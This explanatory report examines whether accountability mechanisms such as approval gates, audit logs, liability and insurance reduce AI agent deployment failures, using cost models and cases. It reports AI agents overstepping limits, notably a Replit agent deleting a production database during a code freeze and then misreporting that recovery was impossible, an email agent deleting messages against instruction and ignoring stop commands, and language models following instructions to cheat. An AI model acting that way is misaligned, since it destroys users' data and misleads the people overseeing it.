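# Do Accountability Mechanisms for AI Agents Reduce Deployment Failures?

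## What AI agents, accountability mechanisms and deployment failures are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change things outside itself. For example, a system that looks up printer paper, compares suppliers and orders it is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about the paper is not. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of researchers, reports that agents already make purchases, send emails and execute code. Some of these actions cost money and some are hard to undo, so anyone who deploys an agent has to decide who is responsible when it goes wrong.

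An accountability mechanism requires an identifiable person or organisation to explain an AI agent's actions and face consequences for them. People disagree about whether such mechanisms make agents fail less often in real use, and almost nobody has measured the effect directly.

### A purchasing agent and its autonomy

Suppose a company uses an agent to keep its warehouse stocked. The agent reads stock levels and supplier catalogues, compares prices and delivery times, fills in purchase orders and, if the company allows it, sends them. The software firm that built the agent and the firm that built its language model are both developers of the agent. The company with the warehouse is the deployer.

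How much the agent does alone is a separate matter from how good it is at the job. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which designers mean an agent to run without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design decision. To make the point they keep one research agent fixed, with the same model, tools and request, and change only the role of its user, through five levels. For the purchasing agent the levels would look roughly like this:

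- As operator, a human buyer does the ordering and the agent suggests a supplier when asked.
- As collaborator, the buyer shares the work with the agent and can take over any order halfway.
- As consultant, the buyer comments on the agent's plan for the week but no longer edits the orders directly.
- As approver, the buyer hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches an order that the company has marked as needing consent.
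- As observer, the buyer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists two other ways to grade autonomy, by the agent's task performance and by the agent's role. Grading by the user's role is more useful here because it shows where a person could have stepped in.

Published designs for purchasing agents differ in how they involve people in approving orders. In *Flowr* (2026), a system for supermarket chains, an agent calculates quantities, drafts purchase orders and shows them to a person for review. It sends the same drafts at the same time to a second agent that deals with suppliers. Unless the second agent waits for the reviewer, it may contact suppliers before the drafts are approved. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a system in which routine reorders go through without human review, while a proposed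 multi-year exclusive contract goes to the procurement director along with the supplier evidence and the rule that triggered the referral. In a scenario in *Think Before You Act* (2026), the approval threshold is $10,000, so when the agent tries to place a $45,000 order, the software suspends it until the supply chain manager approves it.

### What accountability consists of

Accountability has no settled meaning. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) notes that researchers who build systems of several agents often leave the term undefined, and that no definition holds across disciplines. The closest thing to a common starting point comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European public bodies, Bovens describes a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask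 questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. Writers on AI have adopted this definition with small changes. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards the forum uses to judge.

Applied to agents, the relationship comes down to three linked conditions: someone must answer, the agent's conduct can be reconstructed, and consequences follow.

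Only a person or an organisation can answer for what an agent does. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF says in *Agentic AI at Scale*, a survey of expert opinion by MIT Sloan Management Review, that software "cannot be accountable for its decisions and actions". In the example, the head of purchasing might have to tell the finance director why the agent bought 4,000 boxes of toner. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes answering for a decision from taking the blame for it. If the head of purchasing can show that the order was sensible given the stock figures that day, she has answered for it and is not at fault.

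She can only do that if she can find out what happened, usually from an audit log, which records an agent's actions, approvals and delegations so that its conduct can be reconstructed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) claims that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which it breaks down into five requirements. Even a long log can be useless if it leaves out the wrong thing. For example, if it contains every order but omits the catalogue page the agent read, nobody can tell whether the agent misread the price or the supplier misstated it.

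Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them, but he requires only that a sanction be possible, not that it be used, and he counts informal sanctions such as a damaged reputation. Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that there is no accountability without a sanction. Under either definition, a company that only publishes its agent's logs has achieved transparency, which Bovens regards as just a precondition for accountability.

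It is often hard to decide which actor to hold to account. The toner order may trace back to the model's developer, the firm that built the agent around the model, the employee who set the spending limit, or a supplier with a misleading catalogue. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, any member, or each person according to their contribution. Bovens considers the last option the fairest, and it clearly needs the best records. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that some arrangements of people and systems make accountability impossible.

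### Where accountability and prevention overlap

A company can also make failures less likely without holding anyone accountable. It can give the purchasing agent a payment card that works only with approved suppliers, or withhold access to the contracts system. Restricting permissions like this is prevention. Bovens notes that accountability is only one form of control. Orders, budgets and access rules also direct conduct, but without requiring anyone to justify it. Evidence that spending caps work is therefore not evidence that accountability works, though people who argue about AI governance often conflate the two.

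Approval gates and runtime guards can serve both prevention and accountability. An approval gate prevents an agent from taking an action, such as placing an order, until a person allows it. It also creates accountability if the approver's name is recorded and the approver may later have to defend the decision. A runtime guard is software outside the model that can block an agent's action before it takes effect, for instance by rejecting any order to an unregistered supplier. It serves accountability only when it also records what it blocked and under whose rule. Nian and colleagues point out that software can both watch a live action and create protected evidence of it only at the moment of execution.

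The overlap makes evidence hard to interpret. If bad orders halve after the company installs a gate, the pause alone may have caused the drop, or accountability may have caused it by making approvers more careful because their names were on the orders.

Gates, guards and logs are governance layers, meaning review, approval, logging or enforcement steps added around an agent. Liability and insurance are also accountability mechanisms, but they don't add a step to the agent's run, so complaints about delay apply to them less directly.

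| Mechanism | In the purchasing example | Whom it binds | When it acts, relative to the agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of purchasing answers for the agent | One person at the deployer | Before, when the owner sets limits; after, when the owner must explain |
| Approval gate | A manager must allow any order above $10,000 | The approver, and the deployer that set the threshold | Before the order takes effect |
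| Audit log | A record of pages read, orders sent and approvals given | Whoever keeps the record, usually the deployer | During; people use it afterwards |
| Agent identity | A verifiable credential ties each order to one agent and the company behind it | The deployer, or whoever authorised the agent | Before, when someone issues it; during, when it accompanies each order |
| Incident report | The company tells a regulator or the developer about the toner order | The deployer or developer | After |
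| Independent audit | An outside firm checks the agent's records against company policy | The deployer or developer | Before launch, or after at intervals |
| Liability | A court makes the company or developer pay a supplier's losses | The deployer or developer | After; the prospect of paying may act before |
| Insurance | An insurer sets conditions and a premium, and pays claims | The policyholder | Before, through the conditions; after, through the payment |

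Governments have begun to write several of these mechanisms, including incident reporting, into their frameworks. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that it was too early to say whether proposals for agent identities and permission records would be effective or practical at scale.

### Counting failures

A deployment failure is an unintended action by an agent in real use that causes loss to its user, its deployer or a third party. This definition excludes simulations, though they show what to look for. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where language models run a simulated business for a year, some suppliers charge for a full order and ship only part of it. GPT-5.5 placed 17 orders with these suppliers, and in the episode that the benchmark reproduces, it never compared its warehouse stock with what it had bought.

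*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) works through a case closer to the example here. A supplier's catalogue page misleads a purchasing agent, which repeats the same bad order forty times before the monthly review, each time within its spending cap. Whether that counts as one failure or forty depends on the unit, so anyone comparing two companies has to settle on a unit first.

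Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which a failure could have occurred, such as the number of runs or orders. Frequency is failures per unit of exposure, for instance per 10,000 runs. Severity is the size of the loss from one failure, including how far it can be undone. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, separates a cancelled draft, a completed order and a signed long-term contract on exactly this ground, and prices each by the loss that would remain after every attempt at recovery. The three quantities combine simply:

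expected loss = number of runs × failure rate per run × average loss per failure

Suppose the purchasing agent runs 10,000 times a month, 20 runs go wrong, and each failure costs $500. The expected loss is $10,000 a month. The company adds an approval gate, and the failure rate halves to 10 per 10,000 runs. It then extends the agent to all its product lines, which brings the total to 50,000 runs a month. At the new rate, 50 runs fail and the monthly loss is $25,000, two and a half times the original loss even though the failure rate is half what it was.

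Whether the gate helped depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have expanded anyway, it would have lost $50,000 without the gate, so the gate saved half of that. If it expanded only because the gate made it feel safe, the gate contributed to both the larger loss and any useful work from the extra 40,000 runs. Even with runs held at 10,000, halving the failure rate leaves the company worse off if the average loss per failure more than doubles, which could happen if approvers catch the small mistakes and miss the expensive ones.

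Averages also hide losses that occur together. Mohammadi simulated fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company with a daily exposure limit of $250,000. An alert about rising prices prompted them all to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, so a count of orders over their cap would have been zero. But the total exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. With a thousand agents and the same limit, the total was 48 times the limit because there were twenty times as many agents. The parameters are invented, so these multiples don't predict what would happen at a real company.

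Most of the terms in the formula have no known values for real agents. Darapaneni and colleagues list harm per unreviewed action among the quantities that no one has measured in production.

### The causal chain behind any claim of benefit

An accountability mechanism works only if it changes what people or agents do and that change reduces failures. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

Accountability can change behaviour before or after a verdict. Bovens observes that many actors anticipate a bad verdict and adjust their policies in advance. A head of purchasing who expects to answer to the finance director may set a lower spending cap. Kun puts more weight on correction afterwards. His model of accountability starts with a request for explanation, followed by debate, judgement, sanction and finally changes to the AI, which he regards as the purpose of the earlier stages. After the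 forty bad orders, the company might make the agent check prices against a second source.

In a simple model from Darapaneni and colleagues, an organisation complies with a rule if compliance costs less than the penalty and reputational loss multiplied by the probability of incurring them. In their illustration, which concerns India's data protection law, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year and the penalty and reputational loss total 3.5 billion, so a firm complies if it puts that probability above about 3%. The figures are made up, but they suggest that the chance of detection can matter more than the size of the fine.

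A company can comply with a rule without reducing failures. It may appoint an approver, as the rule requires, who then approves two hundred orders in a morning without properly reviewing them. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem for agents that ask for approval. Failures can also fall for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. The developer may release a better model in the same month that a company introduces an approval gate, or the companies that introduce gates may already have been more careful than the rest. This problem is called confounding, where a difference between the compared groups, other than the mechanism under study, could explain their different outcomes.

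### Where the views part

Nobody in this debate argues against holding someone accountable for an agent. When MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked their panel whether holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches, 69% agreed and 25% disagreed. Many of those who disagreed wanted accountability to stay firmly with humans under companies' existing arrangements. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai wrote that "True governance starts with a name, not a framework." These are the opinions of an invited panel, and they don't show whether accountability reduces failures.

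The relevant disagreement is between people who think autonomy amplifies failures unless someone must answer for them and people who think the governance this requires delays useful deployments and prevents few failures. They differ over whether the prospect of paying for failures makes organisations more careful or only improves their documentation, whether a person at an approval gate notices a bad order, and whether the record of one failure prevents the next. It is also unclear whether agents behave differently when their instructions contain rules and penalties.

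Reviewing the orders a gate stops can cost more than the gate saves. In the example, the gate saves $25,000 a month at 50,000 runs, assuming the company would have expanded anyway. If each stopped order takes ten minutes of a manager's time at $40 an hour, reviewing 2,500 orders costs about $17,000, which is less than the gate saves. Reviewing 5,000 costs about $33,000, so the company loses money even before counting the cost of late deliveries.

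## The case that autonomy without accountability amplifies failures

An agent that acts alone has more chances to do damage than one that waits for instructions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody should build fully autonomous agents because risks to people grow as users cede control. Proponents of accountability share this concern but assume that companies will deploy autonomous agents anyway. They claim that these agents will fail more often, or with worse consequences, if nobody has to answer for them.

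The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, has issued a similar warning. According to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*, the society's Technology Policy Council found that neither the White House's AI policy framework nor the guidance on agents that six national cybersecurity agencies published in May 2026 fully resolves the question of accountability. But a gap in the law doesn't cause failures by itself, so anyone making this argument also has to explain why a company would tolerate failures it could have prevented.

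### Kolt's principal-agent argument

Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that anyone who hands a task to an AI agent has a principal-agent problem. Economists use this term for what can go wrong when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, who knows more about the work and may not do it in the principal's interest. A shop owner who hires a manager has the same problem.

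The shop owner can pay the manager a bonus, check the manager's work, and fire or sue a manager who cheats. Kolt doubts that any of these methods would work well on AI agents. Bonuses work on people because they want money, but would work on an AI agent only if someone designed it to seek money, and that goal would then compete with its user's interests. Checking gets harder when the agent works faster than any person can follow. Fines and disgrace don't deter software, and switching an agent off can be costly once a business depends on it.

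So the consequences have to reach the people and companies behind the agent. Kolt sees liability as a way to compensate victims and to make those who build and run agents more cautious. He would assign it based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

Applying the existing law of human agency to AI agents could make things worse, because a principal's liability under that law depends on how much control they exercise over the agent. Kolt quotes a warning from the philosopher Matthew Oliver that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". The company with the purchasing agent, for example, could lower its legal risk by no longer requiring the manager's approval for large orders, even though this would make a bad order more likely.

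Kolt's article is an argument from law and economics and doesn't measure failure rates, but it helps identify four plausible ways that missing accountability could raise losses.

### Four routes to larger losses

The simplest reason is that the losses fall on somebody else. Kolt's example is an agent that runs an online business profitably for its user while discriminating unfairly on price or buying goods that damage the environment. Lawyers noticed the general problem long before software agents existed. Kolt cites the legal scholar Paula Dalley, who observed that delegation exposes the public to more risk because the enterprise does more business (greater exposure, in the terms used earlier) and because an agent may do things the owner wouldn't (a higher failure rate).

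Responsibility can also spread over so many parties that each expects to escape it. Kolt adds to this problem of many hands that anyone who designs or operates an agent might use its autonomy as an excuse. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a working paper based partly on interviews with AI companies and researchers, lists liability as an unresolved issue because no settled framework divides it among these parties. A developer and a deployer can divide it by contract, but that does little for a supplier who isn't party to the contract and can't tell which of them caused the loss. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, reports that only 28% of organisations deploying autonomous AI can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor.

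People can't learn much from a failure they can't trace. Kolt notes that a principal without a detailed record of an agent's misconduct can't correct it, let alone prevent the next case. Buyers also lack information. Huang cites an index of 30 leading agents, of which 25 had no disclosed internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing. Developers may well run evaluations they don't publish, but a company can't favor the safer of two agents if it doesn't know which that is. This effect seems weaker where the deployer is also the victim, because a company that loses its own database will usually find out why without being forced to.

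Finally, an agent can repeat one mistake many times before a person notices. The purchasing agent described earlier placed forty bad orders between monthly reviews, where a clerk who misread a catalogue might have placed one. If a hundred companies run the same agent, the same fault can affect all of them at once.

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make an error. One of Mohanty's interviewees summarises this risk as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps, which is a reasonable approximation when the product is small. For longer chains, if errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of error per step and n is the number of steps. With a 1% chance of error per step and 50 steps, that is about 40%.

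But speed and long chains make failures worse whether or not anyone is accountable. Accountability affects how long it takes somebody to notice a failure. A head of purchasing who will have to explain the orders has a reason to check them every day instead of every month.

### How much care a deployer will pay for

A simple model shows how these routes could affect a company's decisions. Suppose a deployer cares only about its own expected costs. It pays for a safeguard if

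cost of safeguard < deployer's share of the loss × reduction in yearly failure probability × size of the loss

Suppose a safeguard costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million failure from 5% to 1%. It prevents $40,000 of expected loss a year, so it is worth buying for the affected parties as a group. A deployer that bears the whole loss would buy it, but one that bears a quarter would save only $10,000, less than the safeguard costs, and would skip it. The other parties would then bear $30,000 a year in expected losses that the safeguard would have prevented.

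The break-even share here is one half. If a new rule raises the deployer's share from 25% to 40%, the deployer saves $16,000 and still doesn't buy. The rule makes the deployer pay more after a failure but doesn't make this failure any less likely. (It might still tip the decision on some cheaper safeguard.)

Failures that can't be traced to the deployer have the same effect as reducing its share of the loss. If the law makes the deployer pay in full, but victims can prove who was responsible in only one case in four, the deployer again expects to bear a quarter of the loss.

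Even a deployer that bears the full loss from a failure can turn down a worthwhile safeguard if it underestimates the risk. Suppose it believes that the yearly chance of failure is 1% and that the safeguard would cut it to 0.2%. It then expects to save $8,000 and declines the safeguard, although the true saving is $40,000. In this case, an accurate estimate would help more than a heavier penalty.

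The model implies that accountability should matter most where failures hurt third parties and little where the deployer already bears the whole loss. For example, making a company legally answerable for deleting its own files gives it almost no new reason to protect them. But the manager who chooses the safeguard may not be the person who suffers when the company loses money, so making a named person inside the company responsible could still change the decision.

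Accountability also wouldn't remove every failure. If the safeguard cost $50,000 instead of $20,000, even a fully liable deployer would go without it, and on these numbers that would be the right decision. The model assumes that organisations respond to expected losses, and only evidence on liability can establish whether they do.

### Delegation and dishonesty

A related question is whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this question across four main studies. In the first study, 597 participants in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen. They earned one cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

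One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups delegated the reporting to a simple program, and each group instructed it in a different way.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program, from rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| A program, from examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest dataset to train it | 50% |
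| A program, from a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results for them were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how dishonest people feel when they cheat. Writing a rule that turns a two into a six means asking for a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can get false reports without explicitly asking for them, and so avoid thinking of themselves as dishonest. The 15% figure depends partly on how the researchers classified participants. They treated only one of the dial's seven settings as honest, so anyone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. The main findings held when the researchers used the size of the reported rolls instead.

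The researchers then let 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. In the die task, they found no evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than humans. In a tax task, where participants earned money and then declared it, they intended machines to declare slightly less of their income than humans, 82.9% compared with 85.0%.

The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The most effective remedy tested was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were less effective. The four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, so these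 rates may not hold for current agents. A human subordinate can refuse a bad instruction, and a company that replaces the subordinate with an AI agent may lose that check.

In a real deployment, a manager who tells a purchasing agent to cut costs by 10% without asking how is doing something quite like turning the dial. But the participants could earn at most 60 cents from the die task, and those who cheated wanted the dishonest result, whereas a deployment failure is by definition unintended. More importantly, these conditions varied how people gave instructions, not whether they would later have to justify them. The experiments therefore support the claim that vague delegation weakens restraint, but they don't show whether accountability would restore it.

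Delegation can sometimes make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avert a shared loss. The paper also cites earlier work in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. The effect probably depends on the task and on what the machine lets people avoid.

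### The engineering explanation

The rival view is that failures happen because companies give agents too much access and their models are unreliable. On this view, the remedy is better engineering, and asking who should answer for a failure mostly distracts from asking why the agent could cause it.

Kolt concedes a good part of this. Discussing incentives for agents themselves, Kolt says that agents often "lack competence, not motivation". Penalizing a customer service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation would not teach it the policy. Technical limits, however, can work regardless of anyone's motives. If an agent has no credentials for the production database, it can't use them to delete the data, whether its deployer is careful or careless.

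The incentive model also gives this view some support. In many failures, the person who deploys the agent is also the person harmed, and so already has a strong reason to take care. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several commands to stop, but they had no effect, and she eventually terminated the process manually. She bore the loss, had set a limit and was watching, but the software did not enforce the limit.

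Huang adds that permissions often apply to the wrong thing. People authorise a whole task, but software checks each operation separately, so commands that are acceptable individually can combine to cause damage nobody wanted. Holding the person who approved the commands more accountable wouldn't fix this unless it led someone to redesign the permissions.

In its strongest form, the engineering view is that technical differences explain most of the variation in failures, and that better models and tighter permissions will reduce failures under almost any liability rule. Someone can hold this view and still accept that incentives matter.

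### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin had spent nine days building with it. According to a first-hand account from SaaStr, the community for software businesses that Lemkin runs, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent acted during a freeze on code changes, despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent's messages then wrongly stated that recovery was impossible. SaaStr eventually recovered the data, so the lasting loss was much smaller than the first reports suggested.

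Tom's Hardware reproduces parts of the exchange in which the agent admitted to ignoring the freeze. These admissions made the story famous, but they are weak evidence about the cause, because an agent's explanation of its own conduct is generated text and this agent had just been wrong about the backups.

SaaStr's list of problems seems to support the engineering view. Development work and live data shared a single database, and the agent had direct access to it. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing in Replit's architecture enforced it. The agent also had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin already had a strong incentive to protect his own data, but he could have done better as well. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. An extract from Fast Company's report,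 reproduced in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, says that the incident "was not a catastrophic software failure" and warns that users may misjudge what coding agents can do.

However, it was Replit, not Lemkin, that could separate the databases, and its customers bore much of the loss when it didn't. Its website described the product as "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. (Vibe coding means building software by describing what you want and letting an AI system write the code.) On the incentive reading, Replit had too little reason to prioritize safety until a customer with a large audience posted about the failure and outlets such as Fortune (2025) covered it.

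What Replit did next fits this reading fairly well. Within 72 hours its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced these changes:

- Replit would create separate development and production databases automatically, and restrict the agent to the development one by default.
- Users would be able to restore an earlier state with one click.
- The agent would get access to Replit's documentation on recovery.
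- A planning mode would let users discuss changes without the risk of the agent making them.

Replit couldn't have announced all this in three days unless it already knew how to build most of it, so a lack of technical knowledge probably hadn't held it back. Bovens counts bad publicity as an informal sanction.

Replit may have acted quickly for other reasons. It may already have been working on the changes, or it may have underestimated the danger until the deletion revealed it. In the second case, learning of the danger prompted the changes much more than the threat of losing customers did. That threat can't have been overwhelming in Lemkin's case, since SFist (2025) reports that he kept using Replit after what he called "mega improvements".

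SaaStr also says that Replit still couldn't enforce a true code freeze after the changes. The engineering view can explain this as a harder technical problem, and the incentive model can explain it as a company under pressure adopting the cheap safeguards and leaving the expensive ones.

The engineering reading better explains how the deletion happened, and the incentive reading plausibly explains why the fix came when it did. Neither SaaStr's account nor the press coverage compares Replit's failure rates before and after the changes, so the case can't show how many later deletions the changes prevented. The case also provides little evidence about what happens to customers without a public following. If the same thing had happened to a small shop, Replit might have received one complaint and fixed nothing for months.

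### Evidence that could separate the two views

People who favour accountability can answer the engineering view by pointing out that somebody has to decide to do the engineering. Separate databases cost money and planning-only modes take up developers' time, and a company will spend more on them if it expects to pay for failures. This seems right as far as it goes, but no evidence could count against it, because its defenders can credit incentives whenever a technical fix works and say the incentives were too weak whenever a company neglects one.

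The reply is testable only if it predicts something that the engineering view doesn't. It predicts that among deployers using the same model, with the same safeguards available, those that bear more of the loss will adopt more safeguards and have fewer failures. It also predicts that if a new law makes deployers pay for harm to third parties, failures that hurt third parties should fall by more than failures that hurt only the deployer. A better model released in the same month should reduce both kinds.

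Suppose that, before such a law, agents at a group of companies cause 10 failures that hurt only the deployer and 10 that hurt third parties per 10,000 runs. If both rates later fall to 6, better technology is enough to explain the change. If the deployer-only rate falls to 6 but the third-party rate falls to 3, the extra drop of 3 is evidence that incentives mattered.

Even this comparison has problems. Many safeguards prevent both kinds of failure, so a liability rule could reduce both and the comparison would understate its effect. A new model might also happen to improve most at the tasks that affect outsiders. Once companies have to pay for harm to third parties, they have a reason to record less of it, which would look like a drop in harm in their own data. Researchers would need failure counts from the people harmed as well as from the deployers.

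## The case that governance layers slow beneficial deployment

A safeguard can prevent failures and still do more harm than good, because people go without the benefits of a useful agent while they wait for it. Critics of new AI rules base their case on this harm, and they object mainly to the reviews, paperwork and approvals that a deployer has to get through first.

### The critics' argument

Delaying an AI agent's launch also harms people, but they are hard to identify. A customer will complain if an agent deletes their files, but nobody complains about the hours an agent would have saved if its deployer had launched it in March instead of May. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described this loss as an opportunity cost in a 2025 paper. In the short run, a rule on AI takes money to administer and makes people give up some output. In the long run, it also prevents some products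 from being built.

Some officials and economists agree. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, quotes Brett Guthrie, a Republican committee chairman in the US House of Representatives, who warns against "duplicative and burdensome new regulations" if Americans are to use AI at scale. He makes an exception for harmful uses such as malicious deepfakes. The economist Jon Hartley estimates in *AI regulation is coming to your state* (2026) that 30% to 40% of the US labour force uses generative AI at work, and argues that regulating it doesn't reliably improve outcomes for workers.

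Critics also say that compliance costs favour large firms. A company with $2 million in revenue and a company with $2 billion might each need $200,000 of legal advice and documentation to launch the same agent, which is 10% of revenue for the first and 0.01% for the second. Adam Thierer, in his testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), quotes another speaker's phrase, "paperwork favors the powerful". Data protection law provides some evidence for this. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* cites a study of 61 countries in which firms heavily exposed to EU markets saw profits fall by an average of 8% after the EU's GDPR took effect. Profits fell further at small technology firms, while big IT service providers had no significant decline. But the GDPR affects far more of a company's work than a review of one agent would.

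The third complaint is that rules written early fit later systems badly. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Agentic AI Is New—But We Already Have the Tools to Regulate It*, calls writing new bodies of law for each step forward in AI "a fool's errand" and wants regulators to work out how existing law applies to agents. The technology industry group ITI also favors adapting existing risk frameworks, according to ExecutiveGov.

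The EU's AI Act gives this complaint some support. It assigns different duties to those who provide an AI system and those who deploy it, but Forkast's *What is agent compliance* points out that a company whose software directs other AI systems may be both. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as employment and credit assessment, from August 2026 to December 2027. A company that prepared for the original date spent money on compliance more than a year before it had to. According to Brookings, this kind of unpredictability deters investment more consistently than regulation itself does. If so, leaving the liability rules for agents unsettled would also deter investment.

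Regulators who wait before making rules will learn which ones they need only if someone collects the evidence. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that agencies use waivers, pilot programmes and conditional approvals to allow AI deployments while gathering evidence about risks and benefits. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told a panel that more disclosure about how companies train agents would help policymakers decide whether to make new rules, TechTarget reports. Disclosure also burdens developers, but much less than waiting for permission does.

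### What six weeks of review costs

Suppose an agent is worth $10,000 a week to its deployer, after subtracting the failures it would cause without a review. A one-off review holds it back for six weeks, which costs $60,000. Once the agent is running, the review lowers its expected loss by $40,000 a year. Ignoring the reviewers' wages, the result is

net benefit = yearly reduction in expected loss × years of use − weekly value × weeks of delay

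The review loses $20,000 over one year of use and gains $20,000 over two. It breaks even after 18 months. The longest delay worth accepting depends on how long the deployer will keep the agent:

| Time in use after the review | Loss prevented | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $20,000 | 2 weeks |
| 1 year | $40,000 | 4 weeks |
| 2 years | $80,000 | 8 weeks |

A company that replaces its agent every six months and repeats the full review each time would therefore lose $40,000 per review. It would lose less if it kept the old agent running during the review, because the delay would then cost only the difference in value between the two agents. The calculation also assumes that the delay shortens the new agent's working life by six weeks. If that working life instead starts and ends six weeks later, the company gets the same benefits slightly late and loses much less.

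Counting harm to third parties can reverse the result. Suppose the review also prevents $30,000 a year of losses to suppliers whom nobody would compensate. The review then produces a net gain of $10,000 in the first year, but the company still loses $20,000 and has no financial reason to hold it. Critics can count benefits to third parties too. If customers would gain $5,000 a week that the company can't charge for, six weeks of delay costs $90,000 in total, and the review is again a net loss over the first year.

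It also matters a lot whether failures can be undone. If they can, the company could launch at once and fix faults as they appear. If it found the faults the review would have caught within three months, the review would prevent only three months of losses, or $10,000. That is less than the cost of a six-week delay, however long the agent stays in use.

A company may not get to learn from its first irreversible failure. Suppose the $40,000 comes from cutting the yearly chance of a $5 million loss from 1% to 0.2%. Most companies that launched without a review would see nothing go wrong for years, so they could wrongly conclude that a review would have been a waste. If the company would go bankrupt after losing $2 million, its own saving falls to $16,000 a year, and the other $24,000 goes to whoever would have borne the rest of the loss.

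Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses similar considerations to decide how closely to monitor an agent: the stakes of its actions, their reversibility, and what its design enables it to do. According to the report, monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agent. If running the agent costs $1,000 a week and monitoring costs the same, monitoring adds $52,000 a year, more than the review in the example saves. Unlike the cost of a delay before launch, this cost doesn't shrink relative to the benefit as the agent stays in use.

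The reduction in expected loss is the least reliable number in any calculation of whether a review is worth the delay. A manager can count the weeks an agent spent in review but can't count the failures the review prevented. This probably biases companies against reviews. Officials may have the opposite bias, since the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster they allowed than for a product they delayed.

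### Outside approval of software changes

Many companies already require outside approval before anyone changes their live software, and their experience offers some evidence on whether this kind of review is worth the delay. DORA, a software delivery research programme that Google acquired, surveyed about 1,000 people for its *State of DevOps 2019* report. It asked about formal processes in which a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee outside the team that wrote the change) must approve significant changes.

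Respondents whose organisations had a formal approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. This figure is less bad than it sounds, because DORA's measure of performance includes how often and how quickly teams release software, so slow approval pushes a team towards the bottom group almost by definition. More importantly, DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a problem in live use.

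DORA's researchers had reached a similar conclusion before. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes their 2018 book *Accelerate*, which reports that outside approval slowed delivery, had no correlation with change fail rate, and was "worse than having no change approval process at all". (One sentence in the 2019 report, read literally, credits earlier research with linking heavy approval to fewer failures. It contradicts the rest of the passage and is probably a slip.)

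DORA explains the result partly by batch size. When approval takes a long time, teams save up their changes and release them together. If each change has a 2% chance of a fault, a release with one change fails 2% of the time, and a release with ten fails about 18% of the time. The expected number of faults per change is the same, so some of the rise in the failure rate only reflects the larger number of changes in each release. But when the larger release fails, engineers also have ten changes to check instead of one, and the changes can interact. A deployer that needed committee approval for every update to an agent could have a similar problem. It might change the model, the instructions and the spending limit at once, and then be unable to tell which change caused a bad order.

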